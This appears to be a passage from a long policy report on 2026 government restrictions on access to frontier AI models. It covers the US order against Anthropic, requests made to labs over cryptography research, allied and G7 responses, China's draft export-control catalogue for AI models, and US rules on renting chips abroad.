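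According to VandeHei's fuller account, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had been discussing this privately with the administration since the summer. They believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the work and use it to make its own progress.

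On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports of a pause and said that it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. Since two news organizations reported a request, officials probably did ask for some kind of restraint, but how much they asked for is uncertain. The result is also uncertain, because VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies paused. On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

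An export control order could not easily have replaced the request, because officials can ask for things they have no power to order. If American researchers in San Francisco study a cipher and show the results only to American colleagues, they export nothing, so BIS has no transfer to license. Commerce could have required licenses for sharing the results with foreign staff, but it could not have stopped the research.

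The request also fits the threat better than the June order did. A mathematical discovery can fit in a few pages, and nobody can take it back once a rival has it. If the worry is theft, it makes sense to restrict who works on the problem before there is a result to steal. The drawback is that defenders may learn later than they should which systems to replace. In this case, the NSA warned the public on December 2, sooner than the companies had expected, and published guidance on moving to newer encryption.

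### How requests compare with orders

OpenAI had more notice than Anthropic. Officials approached OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6, so it could plan a limited preview, and no customer had yet built a business on the model. Anthropic had to withdraw, on the evening the letter arrived, models that people were already using. But the early warning helped only OpenAI, and a software company that had been counting on the new model in June learned of the delay from the news or from OpenAI.

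A company can refuse a government request, whereas Anthropic risked criminal penalties if it ignored Lutnick's letter. But a request is otherwise harder to appeal. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, could ask a court to cancel the June order because it was an official decision with a stated legal basis. If officials objected to a hospital on OpenAI's list of early users, the hospital would have no order to challenge and might never learn of the objection. If it did, the government could say that OpenAI decides whom to serve, and OpenAI could say that it followed the government's advice.

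Requests are also easier to keep secret. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter within four days, and members of Congress could then question him about its wording, while the discussions about cryptography stayed out of the press for months. That secrecy was reasonable for a time, because foreign code-breakers who learned that two laboratories were close to a breakthrough would have known the effort was worthwhile. Such secrecy is harder to justify for an ordinary product launch. A request may also leave no document for Congress to demand.

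Orders and requests can both lead to unequal treatment. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that on June 22, while Mythos 5 was offline, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model that rivals Mythos, and met far less political resistance. Four days later, OpenAI had to limit GPT-5.6. Officials did not publish any reasons for treating the three models differently, though they may have had good ones.

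Another problem with requests is that they restrain only the companies that agree to them. A developer that cooperates may lose two weeks of sales, while one that refuses loses nothing unless the government retaliates. To treat the two fairly, officials would have to penalize refusal, and the process would no longer be voluntary.

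## How allied governments responded to losing access

The June 12 order barred Anthropic from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to foreign users in allied and adversary countries alike, so a Canadian hospital was cut off along with a Russian intelligence officer. The Diffusion Rule had exempted close allies from its license requirement for model weights, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national. American customers also lost the models, but only as a side effect, and American organizations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5.

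The order also covered foreign governments' testers. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested Fable 5 before its launch, could no longer lawfully use the model. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out such institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a crisis it would share with other countries, such as an AI-enabled financial crash.

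### What each government said and did

The European Union's main loss was an offer of access to Mythos. Chatham House reports that Anthropic made the offer in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the order ended it within days. EU officials wanted to study what the model's hacking abilities meant for Europe. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that no European bank had received the model by June 16.

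Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. Otherwise the Commission, which still hoped to get the model, avoided a public quarrel. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models and praised US efforts to make AI companies act responsibly, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

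The EU was still waiting for access to Anthropic's Mythos when the order ended. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on July 1 that the Commission looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about the model and could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. An EU delegation was in the United States to plan a regular dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Regnier also said that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation".

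Two days after the US order, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said that "nobody has done anything wrong," but that Canada would be doing something wrong if it failed to "build out and diversify" (Tom's Hardware, *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*). In a speech in Dublin, he said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). His government had announced a plan earlier that month to help middle powers develop an alternative to the largest AI companies, so the cutoff supported his existing policy.

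France announced the most concrete changes. On June 16 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said that the state would adopt a model based on technology from the French AI company Mistral. He also said that the domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, had chosen the French firm ChapsVision to replace Palantir, an American supplier of data-analysis software. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that Lecornu justified this by pointing to the events of the preceding days. But an intelligence agency is unlikely to choose a new contractor in four days, so the order probably affected the timing and presentation of the Palantir decision more than the decision itself.

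The British government was less outspoken. Kim lists it among the governments that voiced concern, but the most quoted British reaction came from Al Carns, a Labour MP and former armed forces minister who was not speaking for the government. He wrote that British researchers, companies and hospitals had been using or testing the model when "a foreign government" switched it off. In October the United Kingdom renewed an AI security partnership with Canada, under which the two countries' AI safety institutes will share information about frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). That should make both institutes better at testing, but the strongest models come from American companies, so the institutes still need cooperation from those companies and Washington to test them.

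The table separates what these governments undertook from what they said.

| Measure | Kind of commitment | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| EU Technological Sovereignty Package | Proposed laws to expand European chips, cloud and AI, with plans for large computing centers | Early June, before the order |
| Canada's AI strategy and its plan for middle powers | Alternative models and alliances | Early June, before the order |
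| French state to adopt a Mistral-based model | Procurement and domestic models | June 16 |
| DGSI to replace Palantir with ChapsVision | Procurement | June 16 |
| EU and several European governments join Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain group | Cooperation with Washington | Late June |
| UK–Canada partnership | Evaluation and information sharing | October 13 |

The order does not seem to have led to much new funding. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, writes that hundreds of billions of dollars are going into independence from American technology, but one of the main examples, the EU's InvestAI program, predates the order. Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, also dates the EU package and the Canadian strategy to before June 12.

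### The Évian summit

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from June 15 to 17, while both models were offline. At the opening dinner, several delegates suggested to Lutnick that Washington exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Diplomatic sources told Rose and colleagues that these partners could be countries or companies.

If France were the partner, a French bank could use the model under its government's agreement with Washington. If the bank itself were the partner, American officials would decide directly whether it got access, as they were about to do with OpenAI's first customers for GPT-5.6, and the French government might have no say.

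On the last day, the leaders had lunch with 11 technology executives. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI, and Carney agreed (Constantin, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, 2026). Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on "structured access to frontier models" and on trade in chips, and to exclude China (PYMNTS, *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules*, 2026). He had a commercial interest in an agreement on access, which would have let Anthropic serve allied customers again. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum on standards for testing models.

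Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was more skeptical. He told POLITICO (*West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*, 2026) that an American company could become "unassailable" abroad by "owning the standards and enforcing them". As a competitor, he too has an obvious interest. But his argument had some support, because in June the United States had judged a model's safety by a standard it had not disclosed to its allies.

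Mensch also said that nobody at the lunch had addressed the suspension "head-on". The leaders did not address it in writing either. They adopted nine statements, on subjects from Ukraine to cancer, and none was specifically about frontier AI. They covered the subject in one paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), where they asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss AI's risks and cyber experts to share more information, but did not mention access to models. In the same statement, they called on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but that passage was about energy and other commodities.

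French President Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the summit, wanted to keep frontier models from authoritarian regimes but said that "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies" (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*). He announced a platform for several democracies to set common standards and share information about security. Ministers were due to finish the work in September. Bitter reports that Macron also expected progress within weeks on wider access to the leading American models.

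Allies did not get an exemption while the order lasted. Lutnick granted only one, on June 26, to a list of American organizations and their foreign employees. Axios wrote in early July that the administration was "blocking allies" from the most powerful models. Many allies did lack access to Mythos, but Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide. It is less clear whether Washington formally refused an ally's request or let the idea lapse. An exemption became much less urgent once Lutnick withdrew the order.

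### What the ministers produced

On September 22 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke to his G7 counterparts about creating a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Carney had suggested modeling it on the Financial Stability Board, through which the G20 countries coordinate financial regulation. That board can pressure its members but cannot compel them. A similar body for AI could have told Washington in June whether Amazon's jailbreak was serious, but would have had no power to keep Fable 5 online.

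The main text to follow Évian was a chair's statement from an online meeting of G7 digital ministers on October 20, a month later than Macron had planned. In it, France, as host, summarized the discussion without committing the other members to anything. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the statement from the Japanese government's translation. Ministers saw a need for a coordinated approach to identifying risks and sharing information about incidents, and discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before release.

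Ministers also considered a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work when a serious development with a frontier model affects several fields at once. Four G7 groups, under digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign ministries, already deal with parts of the subject. The idea makes sense because officials from all four would need to talk to each other within hours in an episode like the one in June. But ministers left it as one option among several.

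Allied governments preferred to build on existing work, such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a 2023 G7 initiative in which developers voluntarily report how they follow a code of conduct. By October, 31 organizations had reported, up from 19 in the first round. These reports can help governments compare developers' safety practices, but they do not give foreign customers a right to use a model.

On November 9, the Prime Minister of Canada published another joint declaration, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), in which the participating nations endorse advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Allies had wanted wide availability in June, but the declaration describes it as a common interest and does not oblige anyone to provide it.

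### Pax Silica and the promotion of American AI

Washington was asking the EU for help with US supply chains while withholding Mythos from it. In late June, with the order still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on securing the materials and components that AI depends on. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, counts 24 participating governments and quotes the declaration's promise of "efforts to partner on strategic stacks". A stack is the whole set of technologies from chips to finished applications.

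That phrase is broad enough to cover AI models, but signing did not get the EU access to Mythos, which it was still negotiating for on July 1. European governments may have signed anyway because they need secure supplies of minerals and chips whether or not they get access to one model. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments had concluded they would join Pax Silica, work with American technology where possible and "build around what we can't".

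The order also conflicted with the US policy of selling American AI abroad. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan aims to "drive adoption of American AI systems", and officials had set up a program to export the full AI stack. In February 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, offered to help other countries achieve strategic autonomy through partnership. A government that accepted this offer would want assurance that the models would stay available once its hospitals and ministries depended on them.

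Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary in 2013, compares the damage with the aftermath of Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance that year. President Obama reassured Americans that one surveillance program did not apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries, and foreign customers began looking for alternatives to American data centers. The US government later declassified documents and added safeguards, but the distrust persisted, and the EU's top court has since struck down two arrangements for transferring data to the United States. The comparison is useful because the June order also divided users by nationality, but unlike the surveillance, the order ended after 18 days, and most foreign customers got Fable 5 back.

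White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that the administration was balancing innovation with security concerns affecting "both the United States and our allies" (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*). A model that makes hacking easier threatens European banks as well as American ones. This is a reason to restrict attackers' access, but it also strengthens the case for giving European defenders the model early.

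### Shared rules or independence

POLITICO's account of the summit suggests that the cutoff revived international cooperation on AI, which had struggled since Trump returned to office. The leaders broadly agreed at Évian on common standards, and Canada later proposed an international board. Countries outside the G7 also wanted to help write the rules. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should apply "similar standards" together, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

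Other politicians concluded that Europe should stop depending on the United States. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said Europe needed its own open-weight models or would face "digital colonization". Cohere reported more interest from customers abroad. According to Tom's Hardware, Alex Stamos, who had organized the security professionals' letter, said that even American companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models.

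Bitter argues that G7 governments intend to pursue both access to American models and domestic alternatives, and their conduct supports this. France hosted the talks on common standards and moved its own state to Mistral in the same week. These moves are consistent because a government with a tolerable domestic alternative can negotiate for access to a better American model without having to accept whatever terms it is offered.

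Independence is hard to achieve, however. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country comes close to the United States in building data centers, and he thought open Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some uses. A European ministry that switched to one could run it on its own servers, and nobody else could turn it off. But the ministry would depend on a Chinese developer for the next version, which neither Washington nor Brussels wants.

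Allied governments have done little beyond issuing statements in support of shared rules, and they had announced most of their plans for independence before the order. The cutoff strengthened the case for both policies, but it has not yet led to a binding rule on access or to a European or Canadian model that can replace the best American ones.

### What a standing access arrangement would have to settle

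The trusted-partners idea lapsed before anyone published its terms. A lasting version would first need rules for who qualifies. Admitting whole countries is simple and gives companies certainty, but an intelligence service can set up a front company in an allied country. Admitting companies one by one reduces that risk but lets Washington decide which organizations in allied countries get access. A combined system could have each allied government vouch for organizations under published criteria and allow Washington to object if it gives reasons. The dispute over SK Telecom could then have gone to the South Korean government, which is better placed than Anthropic to investigate a Korean company's ties.

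Choosing which countries get access would also cause problems, as it did when the Diffusion Rule favored only some EU members. Chatham House expects that giving access only to selected countries would increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between them and the rest.

Allied customers most missed having advance notice of the cutoff in June. A hospital needs weeks to test a replacement model and move its software over, but if attackers are already using a jailbreak, those weeks would help them too. An arrangement could require a fixed notice period for ordinary policy changes and allow immediate suspension in an emergency. To keep emergency suspensions from becoming routine, it could make them expire after a few days unless officials showed their evidence to the partners' own security agencies. Safety institutes could keep their access throughout, since their tests would help settle whether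 the danger was real.

In return, partners would have to make diversion difficult. They could verify who their users are, protect accounts from theft, and report misuse and any software flaws they find. Anthropic required its Glasswing partners to meet security conditions, so private contracts already cover part of this. Allied governments could also offer to tighten their own export controls on chipmaking machines, as Washington has wanted the Netherlands and Japan to do.

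All of this would be worth little unless the arrangement also restrained the US government. When Lutnick ended the order, he kept the power to reimpose it if circumstances changed. BIS could make partners' access more secure by writing it into a published license exception. It would then have to change the rule openly to withdraw that access, though it could still do so overnight. Relying on such an exception would also have a legal drawback for allies. They would be accepting the most doubtful part of the government's case, that typing a prompt to an American model is an export that Washington may license.

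## China's draft export controls on AI models

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, a plan to control exports of the country's most capable AI models (商务部, 2026). Under the plan, a Chinese developer would not need a license to answer foreign customers' prompts with its model, but would need one to give them the model to run on their own servers.

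The ministries proposed to ban or restrict the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and asked for comments. The proposal has no legal force until they adopt it. They also ordered companies to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40. This requirement took effect on the day of the announcement and covers exports already in progress.

### The catalogue and the sale of TikTok

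The 40 technologies would join an existing list that the commerce ministry has revised several times since 2001. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, a translation by Georgetown University's research center CSET, shows that the list has two parts. The first part bans exports outright, and the second, which is much longer, requires exporters to get a license. The ministries have broad discretion because they can list a technology to protect national security, the "public interest" or public morality, among other grounds.

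In August 2020, China added personalized recommendation technology, a kind of AI, to the restricted part of the catalogue. The Trump administration was then pressing ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business. ByteDance now needed the Chinese government's permission to sell the algorithm that chooses TikTok's videos, but Americans could still watch them. The new draft makes the same distinction between using a system and acquiring it.

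In July 2025 the ministries added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. CSET reads this as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in these technologies. The October draft also includes 12 technologies for solar power, another field in which Chinese companies are ahead.

### Three tests for a restricted model

According to the annex to the announcement, a large model belongs in the restricted part if it meets any one of three tests:

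- its training took 10^26 operations;
- it has 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten at the time of export.

The first test uses the same number as the US Diffusion Rule, but on its own it would miss many large Chinese models. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with open weights in July 2025, is a good example. By Moonshot's figures it has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, and its training data came to 15.5 trillion tokens. The usual approximation, which counts only the parameters in use, gives:

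6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24

That is about 3% of the threshold. If Moonshot built a successor with twice as many parameters, used twice as many for each token and doubled the training data, the compute would rise fourfold, to about 12% of the threshold. But the model would have 2 trillion parameters, so the second test would restrict it. The parameter test therefore covers very large models that take little compute to train for their size. It is also easier to enforce, because anyone with the weights file can count the parameters, while only the developer knows for certain how much compute was used.

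Unlike fixed thresholds, the third test remains effective as training methods improve, because it would also restrict a small model that outperforms most of the world's large ones. But developers would find it harder to know in advance whether they need a license. A developer can calculate the first two figures before training starts, while the model's rank on the day of export depends on what competitors have released by then. A company could sign a contract in March for a model ranked twelfth and find in May that the model had moved up and needed a license.

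The weights of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), were public by October 22, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, according to RANE's *china beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced ai models* (2026). GLM-5.3 could therefore be restricted under the third test whatever its size. It would very probably be in the top ten if officials counted only each company's best model, but American companies could fill most of the list if officials counted every version of every model.

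### What China would ban outright

The draft would ban some AI exports outright, even if the exporter applies for permission. 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), a report in the Chinese financial press, lists two of them. The first is any large model trained on China's "core data" and then put into service. The second is high-performance agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) whose special or main purpose is work for critical information infrastructure, the defense industry or core government functions.

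Chinese law defines core data broadly, as data that bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests. The export ban covers models of any size trained with such data. The ban makes sense because a model can memorize parts of its training data, and a foreign user with the weights could try to extract that data at leisure. A developer that trained a general-purpose model on even a small amount of core data could lose the right to export the whole model.

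The draft would also ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, but would only restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities, which defenders also need. This distinction is clear for specialized tools but much less clear for general-purpose models, because a model that is good at programming can usually do some of both, as Fable 5 did for Amazon's researchers. If the ability to write malicious code were enough for a ban, China could export hardly any frontier models. The ministry presumably means systems that write such code autonomously, since that is the danger it described when it explained the draft.

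Other AI entries concern hardware and narrower uses. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions restricted entries for designs for AI chips with stacked components, three-dimensional flash memory and voiceprint recognition.

### Hosted use and deployment abroad

A commerce ministry spokesperson answered questions about the draft on the day it came out, and the state broadcaster's news service published the full exchange (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). Asked which ways of selling a model abroad count as exports, the spokesperson said the main question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it.

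A Chinese developer needs no license to let a bank in Brazil use a restricted model through an API, a website, an app or a software subscription, because the weights stay where they are. To install the model on the bank's own servers in São Paulo, the developer needs a license and has to wait for a decision. If the developer runs the model abroad on its own cloud, for instance in a Singapore data center to serve the bank faster, that also counts as an export, but the developer could get an automatic license because the ministry considers the risk relatively controllable.

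American law has the same problem when a company serves German customers from servers in Frankfurt instead of Virginia. The Chinese ministry addressed the problem openly and gave companies a quick way to resolve it. It is less clear what happens when a Chinese developer rents servers from a foreign cloud company, which then has the model's weights on its premises.

The ministry's exemption for lightweight deployment on users' devices, such as a phone that runs a model offline, does not fit the ministry's own principle, because some weights do leave China. The ministry may have reasoned that a model small enough for a phone reveals little about the restricted model it came from.

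The table compares the draft with the two American attempts to control models.

| What the developer does | China's draft, for a restricted model | US Diffusion Rule (2025, never enforced) | US order to Anthropic (June 12, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers foreign users' prompts from home | No license | No license | License |
| Runs the model on its own servers abroad | License, automatic in lower-risk cases | No license outside embargoed countries, if storage is secure | License |
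| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | License | Depends on where the customer is headquartered | License |
| Publishes the weights of a new model | Automatic license | No license | License |

China's draft is much closer to the Diffusion Rule than to the June order. Both the draft and the Diffusion Rule let foreigners use the best models while the developer keeps control of closed models' weights and keeps its foreign revenue. Both also have published criteria, which Lutnick's letter lacked. The main difference is that the Diffusion Rule sorted customers by country, while the draft's tests concern the model and how the developer supplies it.

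Leaving hosted access uncontrolled creates a security risk for China. A criminal in another country could use a restricted Chinese model through an API to look for flaws in Chinese power stations, and the developer would not have broken the draft rules by providing access. The ministry's answer on hosted access covered only restricted models, so it is uncertain whether a company could offer foreigners a prohibited model through an API, even though no weights would leave China.

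The exemption applies only to these controls, so the Chinese government might still cut off foreign users by other means. It has other ways to pressure a company in Beijing or Hangzhou, just as the White House could ask OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 without relying on export law.

### Whether a new open-weight model needs permission

Foreign developers who download Chinese models are affected more by how the rules treat open weights. The ministries would exclude technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Weights that anyone could download before the rules took effect would stay exempt from the controls, as would copies of them.

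The weights of a new open-weight model are not public until the developer publishes them. If the model meets one of the three tests, publishing the weights is an export, and the developer needs a license. The ministry said it would make this license automatic and described the process as "即报即出", roughly "report it and export it", so the developer could expect to get the license almost at once.

Even if officials never refuse a license, Beijing learns of each major release before the weights are published, after which no government can stop them. It could also slow down or abolish the automatic license later without creating a new procedure. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, exempted published weights without requiring any notice to Washington.

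The automatic license covers only restricted technology, so a developer could not get around the ban on models trained with core data by releasing them openly. A company that privately trained a published Chinese model further and sold the result abroad probably could not rely on the public-domain exclusion, because the new weights would never have been public.

Until the final rules take effect, developers have to register instead. The Ministry of Commerce requires registration when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology to someone abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under a foreign owner or controller, or when the ministry gives notice that another case requires it. The company must report who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. It has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the draft list.

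Open-weight releases fit the second case fairly well, though this list doesn't name them, because developers publish the weights under a license that lets people in any country use them. At least two companies acted on that reading. On October 22, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. MiniMax's registration covers some recent and forthcoming models, for both open-source release and licensing abroad, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026).

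Registration means giving the ministry information, and the announcement does not mention any approval. Foreign coverage overstated this step. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), for example, carries a Reuters story saying the two companies "won state approval". *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models.

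*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to a state-affiliated account, both companies finished the process within six days and AI companies could carry on selling "as usual". The account has an interest in reassuring foreign customers, and neither DeepSeek nor MiniMax immediately answered Reuters' questions. The founder of a start-up that sells to businesses abroad told 财联社 that smaller companies had previously had to guess what was allowed and had held back to be safe, so a registration form may be an improvement for them.

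### The summer consultations

Officials had considered much stricter measures a few months earlier. Closed-door talks began in June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The commerce ministry led the talks, and the state planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

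The restrictions might have covered both closed and open-weight models, according to RANE's summary of a July 7 Reuters report. Officials also said they could make it an offense under the 2015 National Security Law to steal or leak a Chinese company's model technology, and could limit who may fund AI start-ups. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the talks also covered unreleased models. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that regulators asked the companies about limiting transfers of key training data abroad.

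Companies warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and keep foreigners from adopting Chinese models, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports. Chinese developers had won foreign users largely with cheap models that people could download and adapt, so a ban on open releases would have taken away one of their main advantages over OpenAI and Anthropic.

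The October draft contains little of what the companies feared. Foreigners can still use hosted models, open releases get an automatic license, and only narrow categories of model must stay in China. The ministry says it listened to the main companies before writing the draft. Their objections probably influenced it, though officials may also have floated the harsher options without intending to adopt them.

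### Why Beijing wants the controls

In its published answers, the commerce ministry gave security as its first reason for the controls. It said AI that writes malicious code could help someone attack critical infrastructure, the defense industry or government systems, and that terrorists or other non-state groups might get hold of it. The ministry also said the controls would help keep AI under human control. It called the revision routine, said it was not aimed at any country, and noted that other major economies control such technology too.

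The security argument explains the entries on hacking, core data and defense agents well, but it explains the three tests for general models much less well. If Beijing were mainly afraid of foreign attackers using a top-ten model, it would not promise an automatic license to publish that model's weights, because attackers could then download them too.

The draft would do little as retaliation against the United States, because American users would lose nothing they have now and the automatic licenses favor the open releases that American companies download. Some of the timing still suggests retaliation. The talks began in the month when Washington cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the United States had long restricted China's access to advanced chips. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, came close to this reading in Global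 Times. He complained that certain countries restrict China's research while forcing it to transfer technology, and said the catalogue would keep China's best technologies from being "cherry-picked" by others.

A third explanation, that Beijing wants to prevent foreign takeovers of its AI companies, fits the text best. According to OODA Loop, two people involved in the summer talks said regulators were asking how to prevent the West from acquiring China's technologies and "star start-ups". The registration rules cover such acquisitions, requiring a company to register when its technology comes under a foreign owner or controller. An American company that wanted to buy a Chinese AI laboratory would have to get the restricted technology out of China, and the automatic licenses the ministry has described do not include takeovers. Beijing would then have the same control over the sale that it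 gained over TikTok's algorithm in 2020.

Under the exceptions, exporters could also get automatic licenses to send chip designs to foreign factories, do joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. China still depends on other countries for some of these things. The ministry promised further help for exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, when members need the technology to build up their abilities or write common rules. Joining could therefore make it easier for a government to get Chinese technology.

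### After the comment period

The ministries accepted comments until November 15. No final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December, which is unsurprising given the pace of an earlier revision. In December 2022 the commerce ministry published a draft with 139 entries and took comments until January 28, 2023 (商务部, *关于《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》修订公开征求意见的通知*, 2022). The final version came out on December 21, 2023, almost eleven months after comments closed.

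That final version was also milder than the draft. The ministries narrowed or clarified some of the proposed entries on frontier technologies after hearing from industry, and the catalogue shrank to 134 entries from 164 in 2020, as the lawyers 段, 鲁 and colleagues describe in *因时而变* (2024). AI companies can hope for similar changes this time, perhaps a clearer top-ten test. But the ministries are now adding to the catalogue, whereas in 2023 they were shortening it to make trade easier.

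Gradient Flow advised businesses in July to keep a backup for any Chinese open model they depend on and to watch how the large laboratories release their next models. GLM-5.3 came out with open weights within a week of the announcement, so by that measure little has changed yet. Until the ministries adopt a final text, a Chinese developer with a model on the draft list must register before exporting it but does not need a license under the new entries.

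## How well access restrictions hold and how much time they buy

China's draft would let foreigners keep using Chinese models, while the June order stopped them from using two American ones. Either kind of restriction works only as long as the people it targets cannot get the same ability some other way. A Chinese company barred from buying advanced American chips can rent them in another country. It can also use an American model through accounts in other people's names, train its own model on the American model's answers, or wait until someone publishes an equally good model.

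### Chips rented abroad

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even to its data center in Malaysia, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). But the same company could rent the chips from a Singaporean owner without a license. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to BIS's cloud-computing opinions of 2009 and 2014.

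The rule of November 19, 2026 narrows the gap by requiring a license for chips going to any data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

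For the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. If a training run achieves 40% of top speed, a typical figure, that leaves 3 × 10^17 operations per second. A customer with that much computing power would need:

- about 10½ years to train a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Diffusion Rule and in China's draft;
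- about four months to train a model like Kimi K2, which took roughly 3 × 10^24.

Using 8-bit arithmetic could halve both training times. A data center below the threshold could therefore let a Chinese customer train a model that is good by 2025 standards, but not one at today's frontier.

A customer would have trouble avoiding the limit by renting a few hundred chips at each of many sites, because chips that train one model have to exchange data constantly, and BIS adds together the computing power of data centers that work as a unit. Work such as answering users' queries is much easier to divide among unconnected sites, so the rule restricts it less.

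BIS also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company that files these reports could keep adding chips to its Malaysian data center without a license, but it would need one if its Chinese customers there used more than the threshold.

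### Doubts about enforcement

Data centers and chip sellers do much of the work of enforcing the rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they must investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership by companies in the embargoed countries. A Chinese company could rent through a firm in a third country that hides its owner, and the exporter needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. An exporter can't avoid asking, because being aware that the forbidden use is highly probable counts as knowledge, but a convincing front company might still deceive an honest exporter.

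The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. The same chips can train a language model, and an operator that rents out whole servers may not be able to tell which of the two a customer is building.

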